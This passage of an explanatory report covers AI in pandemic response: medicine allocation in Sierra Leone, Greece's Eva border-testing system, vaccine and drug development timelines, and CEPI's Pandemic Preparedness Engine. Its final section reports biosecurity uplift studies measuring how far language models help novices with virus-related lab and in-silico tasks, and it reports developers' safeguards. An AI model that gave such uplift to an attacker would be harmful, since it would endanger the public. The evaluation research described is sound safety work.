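| Forecast need, ignoring stock | 135 | 140 | 45 | 95 |
| Smallest expected shortage | 80 | 200 | 40 | 70 |

Using the forecast lowers the expected shortage from 153 courses to 95, and also counting stock lowers it to 70. A perfect forecast would lower it only to about 55, because in the worst scenarios 320 courses are too few no matter how the ministry divides them.

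The ministry can get most of that last gain without a better forecast. It can send the districts the 40, 100 and 20 courses they will use in any case, and hold back the other 160 until new counts show where need is highest. This works only if the second shipment arrives in time.

Slow transport can make an allocation plan fail, so a forecast has to look further ahead than the slowest delivery takes. At the middle forecast, the mining district uses about 18 courses a day, so its stock of 50 lasts less than three days. If the truck takes a week, about 75 patients will go without treatment before it arrives, even if it leaves today.

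### Medicines in Sierra Leone

Sierra Leone provides free medicines for pregnant women and children under five, which it sends to clinics once a quarter. Some clinics ran out while others had more than they could use before it expired. *Improving Access to Essential Medicines via Decision-Aware Machine Learning* (Chung, Bayoh and colleagues, 2026) reports that about 42 percent of clinics' requests went unfilled. Officials had divided the stock with an Excel tool that projected need from the last three months' use, so its projections did not account for the malaria season or outbreaks.

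The new tool uses a random forest, a model that averages many decision trees, to predict how much of each product each clinic will need. Three techniques make up for thin data. The model trains on all clinics and products together, so patterns at other clinics improve predictions for those with few records. Where records are poor, it relies more on an estimate based on how many people live nearby, which the researchers derived from census and satellite data. Training also gives extra weight to clinics that are likely to run short, because errors there do more harm than errors at well-stocked clinics. The tool then chooses shipments using the expected-shortage rule from the example.

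In mid-2023, the government used the tool in 5 of 16 districts, chosen at random, covering 312 clinics and hospitals. Officials in the other 11 districts kept the old method, and the 746 facilities there served as the comparison group. Supplies for those 11 districts were already fixed, so the tool could not improve its results by taking medicines from them. The researchers could not observe patients who left without medicine, so they measured how much medicine facilities gave out. They weighted the comparison facilities to match the earlier trend in the facilities using the tool, then compared the change in each group.

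Facilities with the tool gave out 19 percent more medicine than they otherwise would have, an estimate about two and a half standard errors from zero. Other ways of making the comparison gave increases of 15 to 27 percent. The gain was 32 percent at facilities that had previously run out of something and 36 percent at larger facilities, but it was small and uncertain at smaller ones. Officials could overrule the tool but mostly followed its advice. The government then extended it nationwide, and it now serves an estimated 2 million women and children for $30 a month in server fees.

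This benefit was measured in real use, though the outcome was medicine dispensed rather than illness or death. The comparison covered a small number of districts for only a few months, and there was no epidemic. In an outbreak, past use would be a poor guide to next month's need, so the tool would have to use an epidemic forecast instead.

It is also unclear how much of the gain came from machine learning. On past data, Chung and colleagues' method left 98 percent less unmet demand than the Excel tool, but only 27 percent less than a rule that allocated stock according to the number of women and children in each area. If those figures are right, the simple rule would have removed about 97 percent of the unmet demand left by the Excel tool. The field trial did not test the simple rule, but a ministry without data scientists might do well to start with it.

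### Choosing whom to test in Greece

When Greece reopened to tourists in July 2020, it could test only a fraction of arrivals. From 6 August to 1 November, it used a system called Eva to choose which travelers to test at all 40 points of entry. Eva used reinforcement learning, in which software learns from the results of its own choices. *Efficient and Targeted COVID-19 Border Testing via Reinforcement Learning* (Bastani, Drakopoulos and colleagues, *Nature*, 2021) describes the system.

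Every household filled in a form at least a day before arrival. Eva grouped travelers by country, region, age and sex, and used recent test results to estimate how many in each group were infected, typically about 2 in 1,000. It sent most tests to the groups with the highest estimates but kept some for groups with little data, so that it wouldn't miss a sudden rise among them. Laboratories pooled samples in fives, so one negative result could clear five people. Tested travelers isolated until their results came back, within 24 to 48 hours, and Eva used those results to choose whom to test the next day.

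There was no control group. Bastani and colleagues estimated instead how many infected travelers other rules would have found. Eva had given each type of traveler a known chance of a test, so they could reweight its results. If a traveler had a 60 percent chance under Eva and would have had 20 percent under random testing, each infection found in that group counts as a third of one for the random rule. These are the estimates, as a share of the infections Eva found:

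| Rule for choosing travelers | August–September | October |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 54% | 73% |
| By cases per person in the home country | 69% | 92% |
| By deaths per person in the home country | 73% | 89% |
| By share of tests positive in the home country | 80% | 87% |

In peak season, Eva found 1.85 times as many infected travelers as random testing would have. Its advantage shrank in October, when fewer people arrived and the same staff could test a larger share of them. This kind of targeting helps most when tests are scarce.

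About two-thirds of infected travelers still entered Greece undetected during the peak season. Tests reached about 18 percent of arrivals, so random testing would have caught roughly 18 percent of infected travelers, while Eva caught about a third. Bastani and colleagues did not measure whether Eva reduced infections among people living in Greece.

Eva's results also raise doubts about using published case counts to allocate resources. Models using countries' reported cases, deaths and testing were barely better than chance at identifying the countries whose travelers were at high risk. Reported cases typically lagged infections among travelers by nine days. When Eva's estimates for a country rose, Greek officials could require a negative test before departure. They did so for ten countries, and the early warnings kept out additional infected travelers equal to about 7 percent of those Eva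 caught. The rule also hurt tourism, cutting nonessential travel from those countries by about 39 percent.

A country would need a reliable test before it could run a system like Eva in the next pandemic. It could then use the system to learn where infections were rising, even if other governments reported cases late or not at all.

### Vaccines and protective equipment in COVID-19

There is much less evidence that prediction helped with vaccines and masks. In December 2020, the US government divided the first vaccine doses among states by adult population, a rule any governor could check. The team behind DELPHI, the epidemic model that Johnson & Johnson used in choosing trial sites, estimated that using it to place mass vaccination sites could have saved about 4,000 more lives over three months. That estimate comes from a simulation, and most research on AI and epidemic policy also relies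 on simulations. *Reinforcement learning for policymaking in epidemic control* describes software that learned when to close schools in a simulated influenza pandemic in Great Britain, and *Reinforcement learning for healthcare operations management* describes similar work on vaccination order.

A formula can also go wrong in ways that a person would notice. Stanford Medicine, a hospital system in California, used a scoring rule to choose who would get its first 5,000 vaccine doses. Only 7 of its more than 1,300 resident doctors made the list, although many were treating COVID-19 patients. The rule counted age and department, and residents were young and had no fixed department. The rule used no machine learning, but a more complex model would have made the error harder to find.

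The US national stockpile distributed much of its protective equipment by population, using the 2010 census, although New York's epidemic was weeks ahead of most other states'. This is the mistake in the first row of the three-district example. Taiwan's government began rationing masks in February 2020, recorded purchases on each person's health insurance card, and published pharmacies' stock so that programmers could build live maps. This let people see where masks were and officials see where they were going, without needing a forecast.

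Research on digital supply chains has grown quickly since 2020. Zhalbirova, Arystanov and colleagues mapped 83 articles in *Digital transformation and emerging technologies in healthcare and pharmaceutical supply chains* (2026), but they caution that their results are not direct evidence that the technology works. The most visible topic was blockchain, a shared record that is hard to alter, which can help trace counterfeit drugs but does not show where to send supplies.

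### When nobody knows what is in stock

Every allocation rule in the example needs a stock figure for each district. Uganda's districts could not see theirs in real time even during a small Ebola outbreak. Setting up a system to report stock can take longer than building the model. A project to digitize supply data in Sierra Leone reached only about 8 percent of facilities in five years, according to Chung and colleagues. Their own tool worked because it relied on records the government already kept of monthly use at each clinic and stock in the central warehouse. Fifty-three of Africa's 54 countries use the same software for the monthly records.

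Rich countries have data gaps too. In 30 US states, fewer than 80 percent of hospitals sent the CDC complete flu data in the second week of November 2026, and the CDC warns that low reporting can make its forecasts less reliable.

Even complete records can mislead. If a clinic needs 100 courses but receives and uses only 60, the record shows a need for 60. A model trained on that record will send 60 again, and the shortage will never show up in the data. Chung and colleagues removed months in which a clinic had run out, and used the population estimate to guard against the bias this introduced.

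### Hoarding and export bans

If a ministry fills only half of every request during a shortage, a district that needs 100 courses of treatment soon learns to ask for 200, and a forecast based on requests will overestimate demand. Records of what clinics gave to patients are harder to inflate, but they don't show what hospitals have stockpiled. Taiwan dealt with hoarding by limiting how much each person could buy.

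Supplies that a government has barred from export cannot be sent where a model predicts they are needed. By late April 2020, the World Trade Organization had counted 80 countries and territories that restricted exports of medical goods or other essentials. In March 2021, India halted most vaccine exports, and COVAX, the international program for sharing vaccines, lost its largest supplier for months. COVAX had a clear rule for dividing doses among countries but not enough doses to distribute. Sierra Leone had a similar shortage on a smaller scale. In late 2023, a few months after the tool had gone nationwide, donors sent too few medicines, and the government made no allocation that quarter.

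Panic buying is costly as well. The UK health department lost about three-quarters of the £12 billion it spent on protective equipment in the first year of the pandemic to inflated prices and unusable goods, according to a parliamentary committee. A better forecast in January 2020 might have let officials order before prices rose, but only if they had trusted it enough to spend the money.

### Forecasts that change behavior

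In late March 2020, New York State was planning for as many as 140,000 hospital beds, but hospitalizations peaked in mid-April at under 19,000 patients. The models were probably wrong about the virus, and the warning and the lockdown probably also kept people at home, but nobody can say how much each contributed to the gap. If a forecast leads people to avoid infection, ordinary scoring will penalize it because fewer cases occur than it predicted.

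Forecasters can deal with this partly by stating their assumptions. If they project admissions both for unchanged contacts and for contacts that fall by a third, a ministry can plan shipments for both and hold a reserve until the counts show which is closer. Some researchers try to predict how people will respond. In *Integrating adaptive human behavior into epidemic models with large language models* (2026), a language model estimates how people would change their contacts given the projected number of admissions. The next projection uses the new contacts, and the cycle repeats for four weeks. So far, the researchers have tried this on past data from the autumn wave of 2020, and people may not react to a new disease as a language model predicts.

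## How far can AI shorten the development of vaccines and drugs?

AI can propose vaccine and drug candidates quickly, but that was already the fastest step in 2020. Moderna designed its COVID-19 vaccine in two days and needed another 340 to test it and get it authorized. AI could save more time by picking candidates that are more likely to work, and by helping researchers prepare vaccines for whole families of viruses before an outbreak. Its clearest success so far was identifying an existing arthritis drug, baricitinib, as a possible treatment for COVID-19. The drug later reduced deaths from the disease.

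### Where the time went in 2020

The genome of the new coronavirus became public on 11 January 2020. These are the stages that followed for Moderna's vaccine:

| Stage | Dates | Days |
|---|---|---|
| Design | 11–13 January 2020 | 2 |
| Making the first doses, up to the first injection | 13 January–16 March | 63 |
| Early human trials | 16 March–27 July | 133 |
| Efficacy trial, up to the first result | 27 July–16 November | 112 |
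| Final analysis and US authorization | 16 November–18 December | 32 |
| Delivery | 18 December 2020–end of 2021 | 378, and still unfinished |

If designing Moderna's vaccine had taken no time, its authorization would have come 340 days after the genome's release instead of 342, a saving of 0.6 percent. Even those two days might have been lost in later stages. Moderna injected its first volunteer 38 days before BioNTech did, yet both companies' vaccines entered efficacy trials on 27 July, and the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine was authorized first, 326 days after the genome's release.

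Design took two days only because scientists had spent years studying the related viruses that cause SARS and MERS. They already knew which protein to copy and how to keep it in a useful shape. For a virus from a little-studied family, design could take much longer.

Delivery was the longest stage of the COVID-19 vaccine effort. The first person outside a trial was vaccinated on 8 December 2020 (Watson, Barnsley and colleagues, 2022, *Global impact of the first year of COVID-19 vaccination*). WHO wanted every country to reach 40 percent coverage by the end of 2021, but more than 90 countries fell short.

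### What a vaccine in 100 days would take

In 2021, the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), an international fund for vaccine development, proposed the 100 Days Mission. Its goal is a vaccine ready for initial authorization and large-scale manufacturing within 100 days of recognizing a pandemic pathogen. CEPI's *Delivering Pandemic Vaccines in 100 Days* (2022) divides the time into about five weeks to adapt a vaccine, eight to test it and one to review it. Compared with Moderna's timeline, the plan looks like this:

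| Stage | Moderna, 2020 | 100-day plan | Days saved | What the plan needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adapt a vaccine and make the first doses | 65 | 35 | 30 | Prototype vaccines for related viruses; factories on standby |
| Test it in people | 245 | 56 | 189 | A trial network ready to start; early markers of protection |
| Review it | 32 | 7 | 25 | Rules for authorizing a vaccine on its immune response |

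More than three-quarters of the time saved comes from testing, because regulators would no longer wait for an efficacy result. They would authorize the vaccine for the people at highest risk once trials had shown an immune response, and researchers would measure protection as vaccination went on. CEPI estimates that if regulators still required a completed efficacy trial, development would take 250 to 300 days, even with the best practices of all the COVID-19 developers combined.

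Skipping that wait is risky. The German company CureVac made a COVID-19 vaccine that encoded nearly the same protein as Moderna's, and early trials found antibody levels like those of recovered patients. Its efficacy trial found only 48 percent protection, compared with about 94 percent for Moderna's, partly because newer variants were circulating. The 100-day plan therefore depends on knowing which immune measurements predict protection, and CEPI suggests computer modeling as one way to find them. Such a measurement could save more time than a design tool. If a blood test one week after vaccination could replace one at three weeks, each trial stage that waits for the result would be two weeks shorter.

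According to CEPI's *What will it take?*, a COVID-19 vaccine ready at day 100 would have arrived when the world had just over 2 million cases instead of almost 70 million. In *Impact of the 100 days mission for vaccines on COVID-19*, Barnsley, Olivera Mesa and colleagues (2024) estimated that there would have been 8.33 million fewer deaths by the end of 2021 if every country they studied had begun vaccinating 232 days sooner, with the same rollout and restrictions as in reality. Spread evenly, that is about 36,000 lives for each day gained, so saving even two days in development is worthwhile if vaccines are delivered sooner as a result.

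The estimate of 8.33 million deaths averted assumes that a vaccine authorized in April 2020 would have worked as well as the real ones. CEPI helped fund the study. If countries had used the vaccine to lift restrictions sooner, the number of deaths averted would fall to 5.76 million. Low-income countries account for only 0.26 million of the 8.33 million, since the main scenario gives them the same slow rollout they had in reality. Adding better manufacturing and health systems, which faster vaccine design would not provide, raises the total from 8.33 million to 11.01 million.

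### What the models do

Models that predict protein structures, such as Google DeepMind's AlphaFold, help vaccine developers judge which parts of a viral protein antibodies could reach. Other models generate candidate antigens, the parts of a virus that a vaccine presents to the immune system, or antibodies that might bind to those antigens.

Models can also help when a virus mutates to evade existing antibodies, which is called immune escape. By early 2023, variants had escaped every antibody against the virus that US regulators had authorized for COVID-19. That year, researchers at Harvard and Oxford reported a test of EVEscape, a model trained on sequences known before the pandemic. On past data, it was about as accurate as laboratory experiments at anticipating which mutations would spread. Such forecasts could help manufacturers update vaccines sooner, but they could also be misused.

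A team led by Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory used computer models to redesign an antibody that no longer worked against the omicron variant. The team made and tested 376 of more than 10¹⁷ possible versions, and reported in 2024 that the best one worked against omicron in the laboratory. This is a good use of AI in an emergency because the original antibody had already been used in patients. But the redesigned antibody would still need its own safety trial and production run.

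### Baricitinib

The quickest treatment for a new disease is often a drug that pharmacies already stock. On 4 February 2020, researchers at the London company BenevolentAI proposed treating COVID-19 with baricitinib, Eli Lilly's pill for rheumatoid arthritis, in a letter to *The Lancet*. They had used the company's software, which links facts from scientific papers and databases, to search for approved drugs that might keep the virus out of cells. They chose baricitinib because it might also calm inflammation.

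Three large randomized trials tested it in hospital patients:

| Trial | Patients | Died within 28 days, with baricitinib | Died within 28 days, without |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACTT-2 (everyone also received remdesivir) | 1,033 | 5.1% | 7.8% |
| COV-BARRIER | 1,525 | 8% | 13% |
| RECOVERY | 8,156 | 12% | 14% |

The difference in deaths in ACTT-2 could be due to chance, and COV-BARRIER missed its main goal of stopping patients from getting worse. In 2022, RECOVERY, the British trial that had tested dexamethasone, confirmed that baricitinib reduces deaths. The effect was smaller than in the earlier trials, probably because about 95 percent of RECOVERY's patients were already taking steroids. The RECOVERY investigators also pooled nine trials of baricitinib and similar drugs and found that the drugs reduced deaths by about a fifth.

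Baricitinib's benefit is as well established as that of any drug in the pandemic, but AI's share of the credit is harder to judge. Doctors were trying other anti-inflammatory drugs in early 2020, so somebody might have tested it anyway. It probably helped patients mainly by calming inflammation, although the search began with ways to block the virus. One success is little evidence of how often such searches succeed. Laboratories reported hundreds of existing drugs that stopped the virus in cells, but in 2021 Tummino and colleagues showed that many did so through a side effect on the cells that would not help patients.

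The suggestion also eliminated only part of the wait. ACTT-2 began 94 days after the letter, and the FDA first authorized the drug, in combination with remdesivir, 289 days after the letter. New drugs take even longer. Pfizer started the project that led to its COVID-19 pill Paxlovid in March 2020, building on a compound its chemists had made against SARS, and received US authorization 21 months later.

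### AI-designed products in human trials

The University of Cambridge and its spin-out DIOSynVax used AI to design a vaccine against sarbecoviruses, the group that includes the viruses behind SARS and COVID-19. They looked for features that many of these viruses share, hoping to protect people against relatives that have not yet infected anyone. The first trial, in 39 healthy volunteers, found no significant side effects, according to the University of Southampton's *Southampton helps trial new ‘universal vaccine’ technology* (2026). Volunteers made antibodies that recognize several sarbecoviruses, but Gavi's *World’s first AI‑designed vaccine explained* describes the immune responses as modest and says nobody knows how long protection would last. NIHR's *New ‘universal vaccine’ technology could protect from future virus outbreaks* (2026) reports that a larger Phase 2 trial comes next.

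The first volunteer received the vaccine in December 2021, and the results of the 39-person trial were published about four and a half years later. Nobody was running the trial's stages in parallel as the pandemic emergency faded.

In June 2022, South Korea approved SKYCovione, a COVID-19 vaccine containing a protein particle that scientists at the University of Washington had designed by computer. Their software was based mainly on physics instead of machine learning, so whether SKYCovione was the first AI-designed vaccine depends on what counts as AI. Regulators approved it because it produced stronger antibody responses than the Oxford-AstraZeneca vaccine in about 4,000 adults. They could rely on antibodies because another vaccine was already known to prevent the disease. Few Koreans still wanted a first course of vaccination, and the manufacturer paused production within months.

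Antibodies are at a similar stage. In 2023, the US company Generate:Biomedicines began the first human trial of GB-0669, an antibody it had improved with machine learning to target a part of the coronavirus that changes little. Such a trial tests safety and dose, not whether the antibody prevents illness.

### Vaccines for the 2026 Ebola epidemic

Two vaccines designed for Bundibugyo virus are now in or about to enter an efficacy trial. ChAdOx1 BDBV comes from the University of Oxford and the Serum Institute of India, and mRNA-1469 comes from Moderna. Gavi's *Can two new vaccines help turn the tide against Bundibugyo Ebola?* explains that each delivers instructions for making a protein from the virus's surface, using the same technology as its developer's COVID-19 vaccine. AI appears to have played little part in their development, since the developers already had the technology and knew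 which protein to use.

The timeline shows what took longer:

| Step | Date in 2026 | Days since the outbreak's declaration |
|---|---|---|
| Sequencing identifies the virus; authorities declare the outbreak | 15 May | 0 |
| Oxford vaccine is in its first human trial | By 23 July | 69 |
| CEPI's 100-day mark | 23 August | 100 |
| Efficacy trial starts with Ervebo, a vaccine for another Ebola species | After 13 October | At least 151 |
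| WHO's advisers recommend adding the two new vaccines | 4 November | 173 |
| First volunteers in the efficacy trial receive the Oxford vaccine | 30 November | 199 |

Oxford took about as long to reach its first volunteer as Moderna had in 2020. It had no tested prototype to start from, because researchers had considered Bundibugyo rare and given priority to the species behind most earlier outbreaks. In August, CEPI's chief executive, Richard Hatchett, said that new vaccines would miss the earliest phase even on the most compressed timelines, according to *New Studies To Test Whether Existing Ebola Vaccines Can Generate Immune Responses* (2026). Between 26 August and 2 December, laboratories in the DRC confirmed about 6,800 more cases and 3,400 more deaths. A vaccine available at day 100 could have prevented some of these cases and deaths.

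But a finished vaccine might not have been enough. Ervebo already had a license and a manufacturer, and it still took at least 151 days to enter the Tumaini efficacy trial. On 13 October, the organizers were still waiting for ethical and regulatory approval, according to CEPI's *Final preparations underway for pivotal Phase 2/3 Bundibugyo vaccine trial* (2026). The PARTNERS treatment trial, which had its protocol ready, started after 48 days. A similar vaccine protocol, approved in advance, might have saved about 100 days.

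Doubt about whether Ervebo was worth testing probably caused some of its delay. CEPI gave four research groups $4.17 million to look for an immune response to Bundibugyo virus in blood from people who had received existing Ebola vaccines. In October, idw's *Ebola vaccine induces T cell cross-reactivity against Bundibugyo virus in humans* (2026) reported that Ervebo prompts immune cells that also recognize Bundibugyo virus. Tumaini, which vaccinates the contacts of confirmed patients, could show whether those cells protect anyone.

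The Serum Institute has already made about 620,000 doses of the Oxford vaccine, according to CEPI's *First vaccine designed for Bundibugyo ebolavirus begins efficacy testing in DRC* (2026). That is about twice as many as vaccinators needed in the 2018–2020 epidemic. CEPI and its partners took this financial risk before knowing whether the vaccine works, which nobody had done for the Ebola drugs by August. If the vaccine works, health workers can use the stock at once.

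### Faster design or better candidates?

Skeptics of AI design can point out that developers chose a target within days in 2020 and already knew the target in 2026, but then waited months for trials, approvals and factories. A model that proposes a thousand more candidates does not shorten that wait, and someone has to choose which to test.

Defenders reply that the wait is long partly because candidates fail. Suppose each candidate takes 300 days to test and has a 50 percent chance of working, and developers start a new one only when the last has failed. The average wait for a working vaccine is 300 / 0.5, or 600 days. If better design raises the chance to 60 percent, the wait falls to 500 days. The 100 days saved are fifty times the two days Moderna spent on design. In an emergency, developers test several candidates at once, and better design then makes it more likely that at least one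 works. If four independent candidates each have a 30 percent chance of working, all four fail 24 percent of the time. Raising each candidate's chance to 40 percent cuts that to 13 percent.

The arithmetic is sound, but there is little evidence that AI raises the odds that much. Better antigen design would not have prevented the best-known COVID-19 vaccine failures. CureVac's vaccine encoded nearly the same protein as the successful ones but differed in dose and chemistry. The University of Queensland abandoned its vaccine because a component taken from HIV made some volunteers test falsely positive for that virus. To prevent these failures, AI would have had to predict the right dose or the side effect, and trials in people are still the main way to discover both.

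For some viruses, though, the main obstacle is designing an antigen that works. HIV vaccine trials have failed for four decades because nobody knows how to elicit a protective response. If the next pandemic virus is more like HIV than like a coronavirus, a model that finds a working antigen could save years.

A stronger argument for AI is that it can be used before an outbreak. In Gavi's *Could AI help us develop vaccines against viruses that don’t yet exist?*, Jonathan Heeney of DIOSynVax describes one such approach. Software compares sequences across a virus family and proposes antigens that represent their shared features, and the laboratory tests a shortlist of 10 to 20. His company is developing one vaccine for several hemorrhagic fevers, in a form that should tolerate unreliable refrigeration. A European Union project, PREPAIR-VAC (2026), began four years of similar work in October.

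Money matters more and time matters less in this setting. Bringing a new vaccine to the US market costs $886.8 million on average, according to CIDRAP's *Artificial intelligence could usher in a new era of vaccine development*. Its interviewees hope that machine learning will expose weak candidates sooner and more cheaply. Governments would not have to pay the full price for every virus family. *Preparing for the 100 days mission* (Bennett and Embry, 2025) proposes libraries of vaccines that have gone through early human trials, backed by factories that stay in use between emergencies. If such a library had included a Bundibugyo vaccine in May, the months of early trials could have happened beforehand.

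However, researchers cannot test a family-wide vaccine against a virus that has not emerged. They can only measure whether volunteers' antibodies recognize the virus's known relatives, which is weaker evidence of protection than CureVac had. A library would also need to be renewed as vaccines expire and technologies change, and health ministries have let other programs lapse.

### The Pandemic Preparedness Engine

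CEPI's main AI project, the Pandemic Preparedness Engine, is meant to cover the whole development process. The World Economic Forum launched it in Davos in January 2026. CEPI leads it with the University of Chicago and the European Vaccine Hub (Thomsen and Hatchett, 2026, *How AI is reshaping global preparedness for infectious disease*). The plan is to connect data on virus genomes, epidemics, vaccine designs, trials, safety and regulatory filings, and to have AI agents search across them.

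Wahome, in *Building a global AI platform for pandemic preparedness*, says the Engine will be able to judge whether a pathogen has pandemic potential and propose vaccine designs in "minutes, hours and days rather than in months". For a familiar virus family, that speeds up a step that took only two days in 2020, so the Engine's less prominent functions could matter more. Wahome mentions simulating manufacturing to find the fastest route to large-scale production, which might shorten the step from design to first injection that took Moderna 63 days. Software that prepared regulatory documents as data arrived might also shorten the 32 days at the end. All of these are proposals, the lowest grade of evidence.

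CEPI could test the Engine before an emergency. It could withhold everything published about one virus after a certain date, use the Engine to design vaccines, and compare the designs with those that later worked in trials. It could also record how many days the Engine saves in developing a real vaccine, such as the next one against a virus in the Ebola family.

The Engine would also appeal to someone who wants to cause harm. As safeguards, Wahome describes vetting of researchers and training data, secure computing, and a software agent that monitors use. Restricting access, as OpenAI also does with its biology model GPT-Rosalind, could shut out scientists in poorer countries. CEPI plans computing centers around the world so that local researchers can use the Engine.

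Every design tool needs the new virus's sequence, and governments have not agreed on how to share it. The WHO Pandemic Agreement can't take effect until they settle an annex on how countries will share samples and sequences and what they will receive in return. Talks were still deadlocked in October, and a senior WHO official urged countries to finish by May 2027 (Sassmannshausen, 2026, *Treat Pandemic Preparedness As Strategic ‘Biodefence’, Industry And Health Leaders Urge*). In 2020, scientists released the genome without waiting for an agreement. A government that expects to receive the vaccine last has less reason to allow that next time.

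## How much would the same capabilities help an attacker?

Most uses of AI described so far, such as forecasting oxygen demand in hospitals, would barely help an attacker. Biological design models are the main exception. The evidence on general language models is mixed. They answer written questions about virology better than most specialists, but in the largest laboratory trial they did not significantly help beginners finish the work.

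### Building the protection first

In 2002, the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed that societies try to slow dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones. *Differential technology development* (Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues, 2022) turned this into advice for research funders and regulators. It recommends considering whether changing the order in which related technologies arrive would reduce a particular risk, and uses clean energy as its main precedent. The same team renamed the approach in *Risk-sensitive innovation* (2024).

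Funders can speed up several kinds of protective technology. A defensive technology, such as a vaccine, limits the damage without changing the dangerous technology. A safety technology changes the dangerous technology itself, as when developers train a language model to refuse certain requests. A substitute does the same job as the dangerous technology with less risk. In *Differential Technology Development*, Sandberg gives the example of vaccines for wild animals. A vaccine that spreads from animal to animal would be cheap but risky, and one that does not spread could replace it.

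Sandberg, also on the Sandbrink team, explains why bans are seldom enough. They work best when a technology needs large, visible facilities or when few people want it. They tend to fail when it is cheap, easy to hide and in demand, as software often is. A ban also fails if a single group breaks it. If 20 groups could each build a dangerous tool, and each has an independent 5 percent chance of wrongly judging it safe, the chance that at least one builds it is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64 percent. The same arithmetic favors protective tools. If 20 funders likewise each have a 5 percent chance of paying for one, there is a 64 percent chance that somebody will.

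Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, made a related case in *My techno-optimism* (2023) for "d/acc", or defensive acceleration, where the "d" also stands for decentralized and democratic. He argues that good defenses reduce the need for coercion, because the faster vaccines arrive, the less governments have to police the people who spread a virus. A follow-up, *d/acc* (2025), describes a hypothetical outbreak in 2042 that disappears within two months. In that scenario, buildings already filter their air, pocket air testers can detect the new virus a day after scientists sequence it, and about 60 percent of people wear a mask or stay home when a test indicates they should. These defenses would work equally well against natural and engineered viruses.

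Buterin found the criticism from AI safety researchers most compelling. They argue that if very powerful AI is only a few years away, building defenses is not enough, and governments must also slow the dangerous work. Buterin's answer is to make users, deployers and developers of AI legally liable for harm. If that proved too weak, he would want governments to be able to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 percent for a year or two.

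### Can anyone sort the tools in advance?

Michael Nielsen, a researcher at the Astera Institute, doubts that people can reliably tell protective tools from dangerous ones. In *Notes on Differential Technological Development* (2024), he points out that even a vaccine can become a weapon if one side denies it to the other, although he considers vaccines protective on balance. Surveillance is harder to classify. Bostrom listed it among the technologies that reduce risk, while Nielsen expects it to increase risk by default. Well-informed people often disagree about whether a tool is protective or dangerous, even when each finds the answer obvious.

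Experts have also badly misjudged technologies. Sandberg tells how Soviet censors let the physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev publish work on surfaces that do not reflect radar because they saw no military value in it. American engineers then used his work to develop stealth bombers.

Buterin replies that people also argue about what counts as freedom, and nobody concludes that freedom is a useless idea. Sandberg's narrower and more helpful reply is that prediction is easier when the danger comes from a technology's defining feature, when the technology improves in small steps, or when it spreads slowly. Prediction works poorly for general-purpose technologies because they have too many uses.

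That is a real limit for AI, since language models are so general that nobody can say whether they favor defense as a whole. It is much easier to say what a triage score or a stock forecast is good for, so it makes sense to sort applications instead of models. Nielsen's request for regular, independent re-evaluation still applies, because a harmless application can become riskier when developers switch it to a stronger model.

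### What beginners can do with a language model

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran the largest public trial of uplift in a real laboratory. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, worked alone on five harmless stand-ins for steps in building a virus. The researchers randomly gave 77 participants access to the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and gave the other 76 access to the internet alone. The assessors did not know who had used AI.

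Four of the 77 participants with AI (5.2 percent) finished the core set of three tasks, as did five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent), a difference that could easily be due to chance. The AI group did get further, with a larger share of its members reaching each of 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. It also succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimate that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

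Small gains could matter if they multiplied from step to step. A 1.4-fold gain on each of three independent tasks would make finishing all three 2.7 times as likely. The researchers estimated only a 1.3-fold gain for the three core tasks together, though the range around that estimate includes 2.

The participants' experience suggests why the gains were small. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single language model, probably because watching someone handle cells teaches more than reading about it. The models often gave wrong details on the hardest task, and beginners may not have known enough to notice. Forty percent of the AI group never uploaded a picture for a model to examine.

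This trial is weaker evidence of safety than it may seem. So few people finished that it had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success. It tested models from mid-2025, and today's are much stronger. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as a worst case. The models ran without the safety classifiers that block dangerous requests, so those classifiers do not explain the small effect. The laboratory also supplied the equipment and materials, which an attacker would have to obtain.

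On written and computer-based tasks, AI helps beginners far more. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) compared beginners with and without language models on eight sets of difficult biology problems. Beginners with the models were 4.16 times as accurate as those without, and they beat experts on three of the four sets that experts also attempted. But the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, while the beginners had ample time. The models often scored higher on their own than when beginners used them.

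The result was similar on the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks practical questions about laboratory problems. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) reports that the best model answered 43.8 percent of the questions correctly, compared with 22.1 percent for virologists working in their own specialties.

The two sets of findings are compatible. Chan and colleagues conclude that AI so far helps mainly with digital tasks, and that practical skill remains a substantial barrier. Someone with basic university training in biology may gain more from AI than a complete beginner, because they can ask precise questions and judge the answers. Hong and colleagues found no sign that earlier experience changed the effect, but almost everyone in their trial was a beginner. Chan and colleagues also cite an analysis whose conclusion is that the skill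 barrier is overstated, and they expect laboratory automation to make it easier to turn a design into a physical product. They found no published case in which AI had designed a new human pathogen that researchers then made and tested.

### What developers and forecasters conclude

AI developers have acted as though the risk may be real. OpenAI rates a model "High" in biology if it could meaningfully help people with basic training create a biological threat (*Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology*, 2025). In July 2025, OpenAI treated a model as High for the first time, with ChatGPT agent. Anthropic had already applied stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4, partly because it had found notable uplift in its own trials.

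The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) says that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices. The report calls the choice companies face an "evidence dilemma", since acting early may lock in measures that do not work, while waiting for proof may leave people exposed.

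Forecasters have put numbers on the danger. In a 2025 study by the Forecasting Research Institute, 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity estimated the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. They also estimated it for a world in which AI matches a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, with and without safeguards. The safeguards were protections on company-controlled models and mandatory screening of DNA orders. The median estimates were:

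| Situation | Risk per year | Risk over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| At the time of the study | 0.3% | 3% |
| AI matches top virologists, no new safeguards | 1.5% | 14% |
| AI matches top virologists, with safeguards | 0.4% | 4% |

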